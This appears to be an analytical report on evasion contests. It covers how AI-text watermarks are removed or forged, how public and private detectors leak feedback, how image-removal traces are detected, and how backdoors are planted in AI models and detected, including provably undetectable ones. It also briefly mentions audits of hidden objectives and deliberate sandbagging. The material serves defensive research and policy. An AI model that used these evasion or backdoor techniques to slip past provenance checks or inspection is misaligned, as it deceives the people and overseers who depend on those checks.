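Anthropic concedes that replacing every word will remove the watermark, but expects some of it to survive light editing. The mark can disappear well before every word is replaced, because each word's numbers depend on the words before it. In Google's published version, they depend on the previous four tokens, so changing one token spoils the evidence from that token and the next four. If an evader changes a fraction *q* of the tokens at random, a fraction of about (1 − *q*)^5 still counts as evidence. This is 59% when a tenth of the tokens are changed and 24% when a quarter are. OpenAI's design may differ in detail, but its detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed.

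A watermark that used the same numbers throughout the text would survive rewording much better. But the model would then favour the same words everywhere, and an outsider with enough marked text could work out which ones. The outsider could then forge the mark on text the model never wrote, creating false evidence against the company or one of its users.

Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, tested how much this trade-off helps an adaptive evader. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knows the published design but not the key. He has marked text to study but no detector, and he chooses between erasing and forging the watermark according to the design's weakness. The table gives their results with a small open model, OPT-1.3B. The detectors had a false positive rate of 5%, so a forgery rate of about 5% means the forgery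 had no effect.

| Watermark | What determines the favoured words | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | previous few tokens | 6% | 66% |
| DiPmark | previous few tokens | 9% | 91% |
| KGW-4 | previous few tokens | 5% | 93% |
| KGW-1 | previous token | 94% | 37% |
| SIR | meaning of the preceding text | 87% | 25% |
| Unigram | nothing (same words throughout) | 100% | 15% |
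| SemStamp | meaning of the previous sentence | 96% | 100% |
| k-SemStamp | meaning of the previous sentence | 97% | 100% |
| KeyedLex | grammar of the previous sentence | 33% | 53% |

"Signal erased" is the share of the detector's advantage over guessing that the most damaging edit removed. For SynthID, that edit lowered the AUROC from nearly 1 to about 0.67. Forgery failed almost completely, which is reassuring for anyone worried about false evidence, but someone can still insert a false statement into genuinely marked text without destroying the mark.

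KeyedLex is the researchers' own design. It scores best when they judge each watermark by its worse result, a measure they chose. Before any attack, its detector found only 87.5% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate, while SynthID's found all of them. A company that worries more about forgery than erasure could reasonably prefer SynthID.

The study tested SynthID as Google released it, on small models, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. The erasure score also did not account for whether the reworded text kept its meaning. On the other hand, the rewriting model that was most effective against SynthID on OPT-1.3B had been trained to defeat Unigram, so one trained specifically against SynthID might do better. Carmona and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found training against one watermark helps against others.

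In *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026) studied watermarks that mark whole sentences by meaning, including SemStamp. They did take meaning into account, counting an attack as successful only if the text evaded the detector and kept at least 90% of its content by their measure. Without access to the detector, their attack succeeded on 32.6% to 47.9% of documents, depending on which of four existing schemes it targeted. The best attack on their own improved design succeeded on 10.8%. The false positive rate was again 5%, which is too high for accusing individuals.

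### *Watermarks in the Sand*

Better designs can make removal harder, but arguably never impossible. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang et al., 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that an evader with limited computing power cannot remove without making the text clearly worse. It argues that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold. The first is that the evader can judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The second is that he can make small random changes that preserve quality often enough, and that a manageable number of them could take him from any good response to almost any other.

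The evader makes a random change to the marked text, keeps it if the text is still as good, and otherwise undoes it. After he repeats this many times, the text is a more or less random choice from all the good responses, just as a deck loses its original order when shuffled. The key influenced the text he started with but none of his changes, so the final text is almost independent of the key. Human writing is also independent of the key, and a detector with a low false positive rate has to pass nearly all such text.

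For example, suppose a text has 20 places where either of two words would do equally well, and the key favours one word in each pair. The marked text has the favoured word in all 20 places, and a human text has it in about 10. A detector that flags texts with at least 17 favoured words has a false positive rate of 0.13%. If the evader picks the word in each place by tossing a coin, the detector flags his text at the same rate, and he doesn't need to know which words the key favours.

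The argument does not depend on how the mark works, so it also applies to marks based on meaning and to schemes not yet invented. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on three existing text watermarks and removed all of them with only minor loss of quality.

Both assumptions are plausible for ordinary prose. The second is doubtful for text such as a mathematical proof, where changing one step may require changing several others at once, but such text also leaves little room for a watermark. The first is harder to satisfy when the evader doesn't understand the subject. Diaa and colleagues gave an attacker the detector and secret key for their improved design. The attacker got 85.4% of documents past the detector, but fewer than half of those kept 90% of their content. Wang and colleagues found that humanizers have the same problem with names and numbers.

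An evader whose model is good enough to judge and rewrite Claude's work may not need Claude. Diaa and colleagues exclude this case by giving their attacker weaker models than the provider's, because otherwise the attacker could generate unmarked text directly.

The main reply to Zhang and colleagues is that a watermark can be useful without being strong. Removing it takes effort and can spoil the text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that the evader doesn't know which words carry the mark, so he has to change many words. If he has another model do this and that model watermarks its output, the new text will carry that model's mark instead. Aaronson agrees that a little extra work can remove marks like Claude's, but he endorses the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's case that watermarking does more good than harm in practice.

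That case depends partly on most users never trying to remove the mark. The ICML test supports this assumption, since it caught hundreds of reviewers even though its use was public knowledge. Someone who pastes Claude's answer into a form also leaves the mark in place unless he thinks to remove it. GitHub stars are poor evidence of how many people remove it, because people can star a tool without using it. But a professional essay-writing service or a propaganda operation has more reason to remove the mark than a hurried student, so the text that escapes detection is likely to include much of what defenders most want to catch.

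### Acting last without feedback

Anthropic can change its watermark's key or method for future text, but it can't strengthen the mark in an essay that a student has already copied. The student can edit the essay for as long as he likes before handing it in, so he is the last to change it.

The defender can still improve the detector. Carmona and colleagues tested two detectors on text marked so that the words in each sentence determined which words the model favoured in the next. After the text was reworded, a detector that used the preceding sentence to identify the favoured words kept 39% of its advantage over guessing, while one that tried every possible list of favoured words kept 58%. Trying every list works only if the list stays the same for a whole sentence. When the list changes with every word, as in SynthID, one word is too little evidence to identify the list used.

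The evader also has to decide when to stop editing. A student who tests drafts against Pangram can stop as soon as one passes. Suppose each rewrite has a 60% chance of removing a watermark, independently of the others. If the student had access to the watermark detector, five rewrites would give him a 99% chance of at least one clean version, and he would know which one to submit. Without access, he has to choose one blindly, so his chance stays at 60%. Rewriting more heavily would improve his chances but risk damaging the text.

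Diaa and colleagues' results suggest how much a detector helps an evader. With the detector and its key, the success rate against their improved design rose from 10.8% to 39.7%, and against k-SemStamp it rose from about 33% to 65.5%. An ordinary user of a detection service would get less help because he would not have the key. Makers of removal tools can estimate their average success by testing on Google's released version with their own key, but a customer can't tell from that average whether Claude's mark is still in his essay. Anthropic plans to expand access to its detector over time, which would let more teachers check for the mark but would also help more evaders confirm that they had removed it.

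## A public watermark detector backed by a private key

Anthropic and OpenAI let only approved users test a text for their watermarks. The EU's rules normally call for a free public detector, but they make an exception for plain text. Researchers from Meta and the University of Maryland measured how much a public text detector would help evaders. They also designed a watermark whose owner can publish half of the key and keep the other half secret.

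### The EU's rules on detectors

Independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, to help companies comply with the marking duty in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, signing the Code is voluntary, but the law requires marking, and companies that don't sign must show regulators that their own measures are adequate. On 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section on marking and detection, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

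Under Commitment 1 of the Code, signatories mark what their systems produce. Images, audio, video and files such as PDFs normally need both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text, meaning a bare string of characters, can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories have to watermark any such text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark will be less reliable than in a very long text.

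Commitment 2 requires signatories to offer a free detector for their marks, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users. If the general public may see the content, they must also have access to the detector. For free-form text, however, signatories may restrict access to "verified expert end-users with a legitimate need", much the same groups that Anthropic admits to its private preview. The stated reason is that text detectors are less reliable and may mislead people. The passage does not mention evaders who test their edits. The restriction must end once better text detectors become the state of the art. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of questions and answers, promises a review of the Code at least every two years.

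Commitment 3 covers evasion in its robustness requirements. As far as is technically feasible, marks must survive ordinary processing, which for text includes replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating into another language and back. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as removing a mark or copying it onto other content, and measure how well their detector detects tampering with a mark.

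The Code encourages limits on the number of queries, but it entitles the expert groups to unlimited free queries. It also requires signatories to delete each submitted text immediately after testing it, so a provider can't keep an evader's drafts and later match them with the finished essay.

### What each level of feedback is worth

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) compared evaders with four levels of detector feedback. At the first level, there is no public detector and the evader edits blindly. At the second, the detector answers only yes or no. At the third, it gives the text's p-value, the probability that an unmarked text would score at least as high by chance. At the fourth, it gives a score for every token. The researchers found that p-values are nearly as useful to an evader as token scores, because he can estimate those scores by comparing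 the p-values of slightly different texts. This takes at least twice as many queries, and a provider could limit the number of queries.

The researchers had an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write watermarked answers to 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum. They tried to remove the watermark by having a smaller model rephrase the whole answer or by replacing about a tenth of the words. They also tried to forge the watermark in answers written by people. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a Gumbel-max watermark with a single key, when the detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%.

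| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Keeping the detector secret gives little protection against rephrasing. An evader with no feedback from the detector still removed the watermark from seven in ten texts by paraphrasing them. With access to a yes-or-no detector, the evader removed it from about eight in ten. He could try gentle paraphrases first and stop at the first one that passed, and his texts also stayed slightly closer to the originals.

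Retries would have helped the evader far more if they had been independent, but his first paraphrases were milder, and an answer with a strong watermark probably tends to keep it through several paraphrases.

Yes-or-no answers were almost useless for forgery. A human text usually scores so far below the threshold that changing a word doesn't change the verdict, so the evader can't tell whether he is making progress. A score for every token lets him see which changes help. With these scores, forgery by rephrasing succeeded 78.6% of the time against another well-known type of watermark, which makes the model favour words from a secret "green list".

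Milis and colleagues conclude that providers should not release a fully transparent detector. This matters for companies following the Code, which lets them supply a detector as a published specification, downloadable software or an online service. With an ordinary secret-key watermark, the first two could show evaders how the detector works. The Code also allows detectors to show which parts of a text came from AI, which could help a forger almost as much as token scores. An online service that answers only yes or no reveals much less.

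### Publishing half the key

The defence builds on TextSeal, a two-key watermark from Meta. Each time the model chooses a token, a coin toss decides which key supplies the random numbers. The provider can publish a detector for one key and keep the other key private. Anyone can then check for the public half of the mark, while the provider can check both halves and compare them.

In an unaltered text, the two keys should give similar scores, because each had the same chance of influencing every word. An evader who follows the public detector's scores changes the public half of the watermark more than the private half, and the provider can look for the resulting gap between the two scores.

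Suppose someone changes six words of a human text to make it look watermarked. Each word gets a score from each key, calculated as in any Gumbel-max watermark.

| Word | Public score | Private score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | +1 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.4 | +3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | +1 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | +2 |
| Total | 12.6 | 4.6 | +8 |

Without tampering, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Six differences have 2^6 = 64 possible combinations of signs. Four of these give a total of 8 or more: the one with no minus signs, and the three with a single minus sign, on a difference of 1. The p-value is therefore 4/64, or about 6%, which is weak evidence of forgery. To reach a threshold of 0.1%, the test needs at least ten words, even if every difference is positive, because 1/2^10 is just under 0.1%. A text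 of several hundred words has too many combinations to list, so Milis and colleagues draw 50,000 at random. To test for removal, they look for an unusually low total.

The provider first combines both keys' scores to decide whether the text is marked. If it is, the provider tests for forgery; otherwise, it tests for removal. In one of the researchers' examples, an evader with access to the public scores rephrased a person's answer about flat taxes. Both the public detector and the combined test wrongly classified the result as marked, but the gap between the keys' scores had a p-value of 0.024%, so the provider would have recognised the forgery. In another example, the evader changed a few words in an answer about the video game *No Man's Sky*. The p-value for the gap was 0.77%, above the threshold, so the forgery succeeded.

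This defence works well against evaders who don't know about the second test. When they used the public scores to replace a fifth of the words in marked texts, 99.9% got past the public detector but only 2.9% got past both of the provider's tests. Replacing the same share of words without the scores worked about 26% of the time, so these evaders would have done better without the public detector. Forgeries made using the public scores fooled the public detector 99.3% of the time and the provider 18.8% of the time.

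### Evaders who know about the second test

An adaptive evader can try to change the public score enough to reverse the provider's verdict without creating a suspicious gap. Milis and colleagues tested each attack at three levels of caution. The table shows the most successful level for each attack, counting only texts that got past both of the provider's tests.

| Attack | No detector | Public scores, aware of second test |
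|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| Removal by word edits | 25.6% | 30.7% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | close to 0% | 5.9% |
| Forgery by word edits | close to 0% | 44.7% |

Even with a private key, publishing the detector's scores isn't safe. Rephrasing removes nearly every watermark because it damages both halves, leaving little difference between them for the provider to detect. Forging a watermark by editing words works almost half the time with access to the detector, but hardly ever without it.

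Evaders who get only a yes or no do much worse. In one experiment, they could replace up to 40% of the words. Those who stopped as soon as the text passed the public detector beat the provider's tests only 10.3% of the time. They had stopped too early, because the private half of the mark was usually still strong enough for the combined test to detect. Evaders who knew this and made three times as many edits as they needed to pass the public detector, within the 40% limit, succeeded 68.4% of the time. Those who ignored the detector and used up the limit succeeded 75.3% of the time, though they changed the text slightly more.

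These results support a public detector that answers only yes or no, if a private key backs it up. It would add little to the risk of removal, which is already high, and almost nothing to the risk of forgery. The choice of rephrasing model can matter more than access to a detector. When the researchers blindly rephrased the texts with two other small models, 98.5% and 99.1% lost the mark, and the gap test caught none of these. They tried making the public half more fragile than the private half, so that even blind rephrasing would create a gap, but this weakened the combined test more than it improved the gap test.

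Splitting the key also weakens the watermark. Blind rephrasing got 82.0% of texts past the combined test, compared with 70.4% for the single-key version. The public also gets a less accurate detector than the provider. At full length, the public detector missed 9.0% of unaltered marked texts, while the combined test missed 1.7%. On the first 100 tokens, the public detector found 24.6% of marks, while the combined test found 57.7%.

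The removal test gives honest writers a second way to be falsely accused, because unmarked text goes through it too. With both thresholds set for a 0.1% false positive rate, about 20 in 10,000 human-written essays would be falsely flagged, half of them for having had a watermark removed.

A reader who has only the public detector can't run the gap test. A newspaper that received a forgery that fooled the public detector would have to ask the provider, or a partner with access to both keys, to check it. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full test to social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism services, which would leave some of the current restrictions in place.

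It is uncertain how well the results apply to commercial watermarks, because the researchers used their own implementations and fairly small open models. They also split the key of a SynthID-Text watermark, the type that Claude's is based on, and the defence again caught most evaders who used the public scores. But their adaptive evaders attacked only the Gumbel-max version, and those with yes-or-no access only replaced words. Results varied widely between languages. After evaders used the public scores to replace a fifth of the words, 1.4% of English texts and 63.9% of Hindi texts got past both of the provider's tests, though each figure is based on about 70 texts.

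Most of the researchers work at Meta, which may have to offer such a detector itself. Meta announced that it would sign the Code in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), and mentioned a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI.

### Traces of removal in images

The gap test is meant for evaders who used the public detector, and it almost never detects rephrasing done without that detector. For images, defenders have found a second test that works even when the evader had no detector, because removing an image watermark tends to leave its own traces.

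Removal contests have not included these traces in their scoring. In *Erasing the Invisible*, a competition at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, entrants got points for making a watermark undetectable and for preserving image quality. According to the *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), the detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%, and entrants could check their results on the leaderboard up to five times a day. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) reports that even the team that came fifth out of 65 participants removed the mark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality. Newer methods damage images less visibly. MBZUAI's *The watermark that wasn't there* (2026) describes a picture processed by one of them, RAVEN, as indistinguishable by eye from the original.

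Evennou and Kijak (2026), in *The Forensic Cost of Watermark Removal*, argue that an evader also needs to hide the removal itself. Their classifier, trained on the statistical traces of removal, performed well at a false positive rate of 0.1% on every removal method they tested. Milis and colleagues modelled their two-stage test for text on this work.

Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, trained a separate forensic detector for each of six removal methods. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each recognised at least 99% of the images its method had processed. A single detector for all six recognised 97.6%. They then ran five of the methods on 150 watermarked images each and counted how many results met all three of an evader's goals.

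| Removal method | Mark gone | Close to the original | Passed forensic detector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| *Watermarks in the Sand* | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one image in 750 met all three goals. The detectors recognise the processing whether or not it worked, so they flagged all 150 WatermarkAttacker images even though it removed only one mark. The last row is an image version of the random-edit method behind the proof that no watermark can be strong. That proof shows that the mark can be removed while keeping the quality, but not that the result will look like an unedited image.

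The forensic detectors had a large advantage because the researchers trained them on thousands of examples from the method they had to recognise. The study doesn't show that they would recognise a new method. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined how many examples a defender needs by training a detector for each of 23 kinds of processing, using only 100 processed images per detector. On average, the detectors found 83–88% of processed images at a false positive rate of 1%, depending on image size and whether the unprocessed images had watermarks. They generally did worse on types of watermark not in the training data. A defender could therefore respond to a new removal tool fairly quickly, but would first have to identify it and obtain some of its output.

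An evader can adapt to a forensic detector too. Goonatilake and Ateniese altered images from one removal method to fool a fixed detector, and 99.97% of them passed. They trained a new detector on the altered images, and it separated them from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 1.000. An evader could adapt again, but only for images he hasn't released. He can't change copies that other people have saved, so the defender can re-examine those with the new detector.

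In another experiment, the researchers used their own forensic classifiers to search for edits that would remove the mark without leaving traces. None of the 30 resulting images did both. The mark was gone from 26, but a forensic detector that the search had not used flagged all of them. The other four passed that detector but still carried the mark.

In principle, an evader can remove a watermark without leaving traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove this for an idealised model, where the evader replaces only the fine detail that carries the mark and draws the new detail from the range found in ordinary versions of the same picture. The resulting image has exactly the same statistics as an unmarked one, so no detector can do better than guess. They don't know how to build such a remover for real image generators.

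Ordinary processing, such as JPEG compression, is a more immediate problem for defenders. At a 1% false positive rate, an earlier version of the researchers' detector found 96.6% of UnMarker's images when they were saved as JPEGs at quality level 90, but only 74.5% at level 75. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 91.9% at level 90 and 27.8% at level 85. The researchers had already trained the detector on ten kinds of light edit, including JPEG compression. Training it specifically for the quality levels a platform expects might help, but they did not test this.

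Innocent people also edit images in ways that can look like removal. Cropping and resizing are common edits, and they can erase some watermarks. Twelve of the 23 kinds of processing that Yang and colleagues studied were basic signal or geometric operations, and their detectors show that someone applied a particular operation, but not why. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested their detectors on images processed with milder, harmless versions of the removal processes, and the detectors flagged between 0.4% and 4% of them.

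Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a large platform. If one image has had its watermark removed for every 1,000 ordinary images, only about one flagged image in eleven will be a real case. Goonatilake and Ateniese recommend using the scores to choose images for closer examination, not as proof of wrongdoing. The Code takes a similarly cautious approach to forensic detection, which it defines broadly as recognising AI content without relying on a mark. It makes such detectors optional, describes them as not yet mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements, and lets signatories restrict the results to verified experts.

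## Backdoor detection, where the defender inspects a finished model

The evader in this contest has planted a backdoor in an AI model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only on a special input, called the trigger. The evader might be a contractor who trained the model, a stranger who uploaded it to a public library, or an employee with access to its files. The defender inspects the model to find out whether it has a backdoor. Once the defender has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the evader cannot change that copy.

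Few contests favour the defender as heavily as this one. The evader gets one chance to tamper with the model and no feedback from the inspection. The defender can look at every weight, run the model as often as he likes, keep it for years and use methods invented after the evader finished. He is the last to change his method, the last to see the other side's choice and the last to act on the model, so if defenders still lose, the order of moves can't be the reason.

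Many defenders voluntarily give up part of this advantage. A company that wants to use a model next week can't wait for better inspection methods, so it has to rely on current ones, which the evader can study before planting the backdoor.

### Methods of inspection

The most obvious method is a behavioural test, in which the defender runs the model on many inputs and looks for strange outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but random checks are very unlikely to include a rare trigger. If one application in a billion would set off the backdoor, ten million random tests have about a 1% chance of including one.

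Trigger reconstruction works backwards from the planted behaviour. To inspect an image classifier, the defender takes each label, such as "stop sign", and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier give every picture that label. If most labels require changes to hundreds of pixels and one requires only a dozen, those dozen pixels are probably a trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method, worked this way. Text is harder to search because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a word all at once. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens also has about 125 trillion possible three-token triggers.

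Detection based on weight statistics doesn't require running the model. The defender summarizes the weights in each layer, such as by their average and spread, and trains a classifier on the summaries of models known to be clean or backdoored.

### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, compared such methods for several years in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests. For each round, the evaluators built a collection of clean and backdoored models and divided it into three sets. They published the first so that teams could develop detectors. The US standards agency, NIST, kept the second on its own computers and scored the teams' detectors on it. A team could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours.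 Teams could use these scores to tune their detectors to the second set, so the evaluators used the third to check for this.

So the defenders got feedback and could try again, while the backdoored models in each round stayed the same. The evaluators made the task harder from round to round. They started with image classifiers in 2020 and later added models for language tasks, malware detection and simple games, then large language models in 2024. They also published fewer examples over time, and in some late rounds teams received only one clean and one backdoored model.

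Weight statistics were fast and worked best on small models when the defender had clean models for comparison, but they did much worse on large models. Reese and colleagues explain that a network with far more capacity than its task requires has plenty of room for a backdoor, and the backdoor's effect on the weights is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Trigger reconstruction took much more computing but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models. Neither method transferred easily between kinds of AI, and a detector designed for images needed a lot of work before it could inspect language models.

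The programme also found that clean models can have triggers. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. A defender who reconstructs a working trigger therefore hasn't proved that anyone tampered with the model, but he has found a weakness that may be enough reason not to use the model.

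In its last year, TrojAI also tested whether teams could remove backdoors without spoiling the models. For language models, the evaluators calculated

fidelity = (*A* − *A*′)/*A* × *M*′/*M*,

where *A* and *A*′ are the shares of triggered inputs that produced the planted behaviour before and after the repair, and *M* and *M*′ are the model's scores on a general knowledge exam. A repair that reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% and the exam score from 60% to 57% would have a fidelity of 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. On a leaderboard from the end of 2024, the best entry scored 0.52, and one labelled as an example scored 0.45. The report calls complete removal an unsolved problem. It is gloomier still about detection in large language models, for which it considers traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

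The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS conference, had a separate track for evaders, who tried to build backdoored networks that were harder to detect. The 2023 edition, also at NeurIPS, moved to language models and told entrants which outputs the organisers had planted. Entrants could find many inputs that produced those outputs, but they seldom found the triggers the organisers had used.

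### Scanners for language models

Twelve days after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models. It works without a clean copy of the model or prior knowledge of the trigger or planted behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that the scanner uses three common features of backdoors.

First, models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. When the researchers gave a backdoored model only the special markers that normally structure a conversation, it often reproduced fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. Second, a trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost independently of the other words, and its output becomes much more predictable. Third, triggers are imprecise. Part of a trigger often works, and in some models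 a single token is enough. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a defender searching for one working token has 50,000 possibilities to try, compared with 125 trillion for a three-token trigger.

The scanner collects the text that the model leaks, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by how strongly they show these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. This is a much better result than the TrojAI report would suggest, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false positives are rare. A scanner with a 20% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

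The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. On six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, which can take many forms, it reconstructed a working trigger for most. It may also miss triggers that depend on context and have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined one such backdoor, triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. The researchers sampled 512 outputs from the model to see whether it would leak anything useful. Only one, a question about a Harry Potter title, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The researchers' scoring method ranked that output second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. This was only one backdoor, but the result suggests that leaked text is a poor guide when the trigger is a theme or an attitude.

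Flagging a model is also easier than finding out what is wrong with it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, covers several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to evade detection. Some of the methods tested could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that can make even an untampered model break its rules. This resembles the 2023 challenge and TrojAI's grass-and-cow problem. Without the trigger, a defender has little evidence against a supplier who denies planting one.

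In November 2026, another group at Microsoft, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, planted backdoors by editing a model's weights directly, then had AI agents build detectors for such edits (*Lazare, veni foras*, 2026). Without a clean copy for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If 10 of the 10,000 models in a public library had such a backdoor, the detectors would catch about nine of them and also flag 969 clean models.

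Comparing a model with its original weights is much more reliable. Ordinary further training changes many weights slightly, whereas these edits changed a few groups of weights a great deal. One of the researchers, quoted in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), says that reliable detection requires this comparison and that no scan can prove a model safe. TrojAI's evaluators had reached a similar view. They trained models from scratch where they could, partly because detection was significantly easier when all the models in a round came from one known source. The comparison assumes that the original is clean, so it can't expose a backdoor that the first developer planted.

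Other kinds of access help too. In a blind audit in 2025, Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which defenders looked for models that deliberately underperformed.

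### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

Contests can only show how well current defenders detect existing backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that research without formal definitions could become a "cat-and-mouse" game between new backdoors and new detectors. They proved that, in two situations, someone could plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection would ever find. An inspection is efficient if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every possible trigger is not efficient, because the time required grows exponentially.

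Their first result works for any classifier, but only against a black-box inspector, who can run the model but not look inside it. It uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest and changes its answer when the signature is valid. To find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which he can't do as long as the signature scheme is secure, however many inputs he tries.

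A white-box inspector, who can read the weights, is in a stronger position. He still couldn't produce a working trigger, but he might notice the model's machinery for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide. A bank that found such machinery in its loan model would have good reason to reject the model.

Their second result covers white-box inspectors too, but only for a few simple kinds of model. One is a network with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights is random. An honest developer draws those weights from a standard bell curve and trains only the rest. The evader trains the model the same way but draws the first set from a distribution with a secret pattern. Any efficient test that could distinguish the two distributions could also be used to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe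 is hard. An inspector with all the weights and training data can therefore still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. That follows from their proofs, but the proofs don't show that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to find. The researchers also left open whether their white-box backdoor could survive if nearly all of a model's weights were trained, as they are in a modern language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to a more general setting and stresses that the earlier white-box result applies only to very specific algorithms.

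The evader activates the second backdoor by making the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the key. A bank that caught one fraudulent application, and knew what the honest version looked like, could then search its records for others. The signature backdoor lacks this weakness because seeing any number of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

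The defender could also have prevented the second backdoor by acting earlier. If the bank supplied the random numbers itself and required proof that the company had used them, the company could not hide the pattern. Such proofs take far more computing than the training itself, and they don't help a bank that relies on the company to decide how to train the model. Where they are practical, though, a defender who sets conditions before the evader begins can prevent a backdoor that no efficient inspection could detect afterwards.

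### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender an easier task. The defender has the model's weights and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. A company could do this while the model is in use, by checking each input before acting on the model's answer. If the evader can tamper with the model only once, this is like giving the defender an extra turn after the evader's.

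The game involves functions that output 0 or 1, all from a class that both sides know, such as decision trees of a certain size. The moves are as follows.

1. The evader, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function and the odds with which each input occurs.
2. Chance draws the trigger according to those odds.
3. The evader sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It has to disagree with the original on the trigger, but can disagree on no more than a share ε (epsilon) of all inputs, weighted by the odds.
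4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: the original function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. He has to say which it is.

In a simple example, the class consists of electronic locks that have 1,000 equally likely codes and open for exactly one of them. The evader chooses a lock that opens for 123, and 742 is drawn at random as the trigger. He hands over a lock that opens for 742 instead. The two locks respond differently to only those two codes, so ε is 0.002, and somebody who tried 100 random codes would have an 82% chance of noticing no difference.

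But the defender is given a code as well as a lock. If the code opens the lock, he should say it is the trigger, because a random code opens an honest lock only once in 1,000 times. He wins 99.9% of the time. He loses only if a random code opens the honest lock, or if the randomly chosen trigger is 123, because the backdoored lock must then stay shut for that code.

Christiano and colleagues draw the trigger after the evader has chosen the original but before he chooses the backdoored version. If the evader knew the trigger was 742 before choosing the original, he could choose an original lock that opens for 742 and a second lock that opens for some other random code, which would remove a backdoor instead of planting one. Whichever lock the defender received, the code that came with it would almost always fail to open it, so he could only guess which lock he had.

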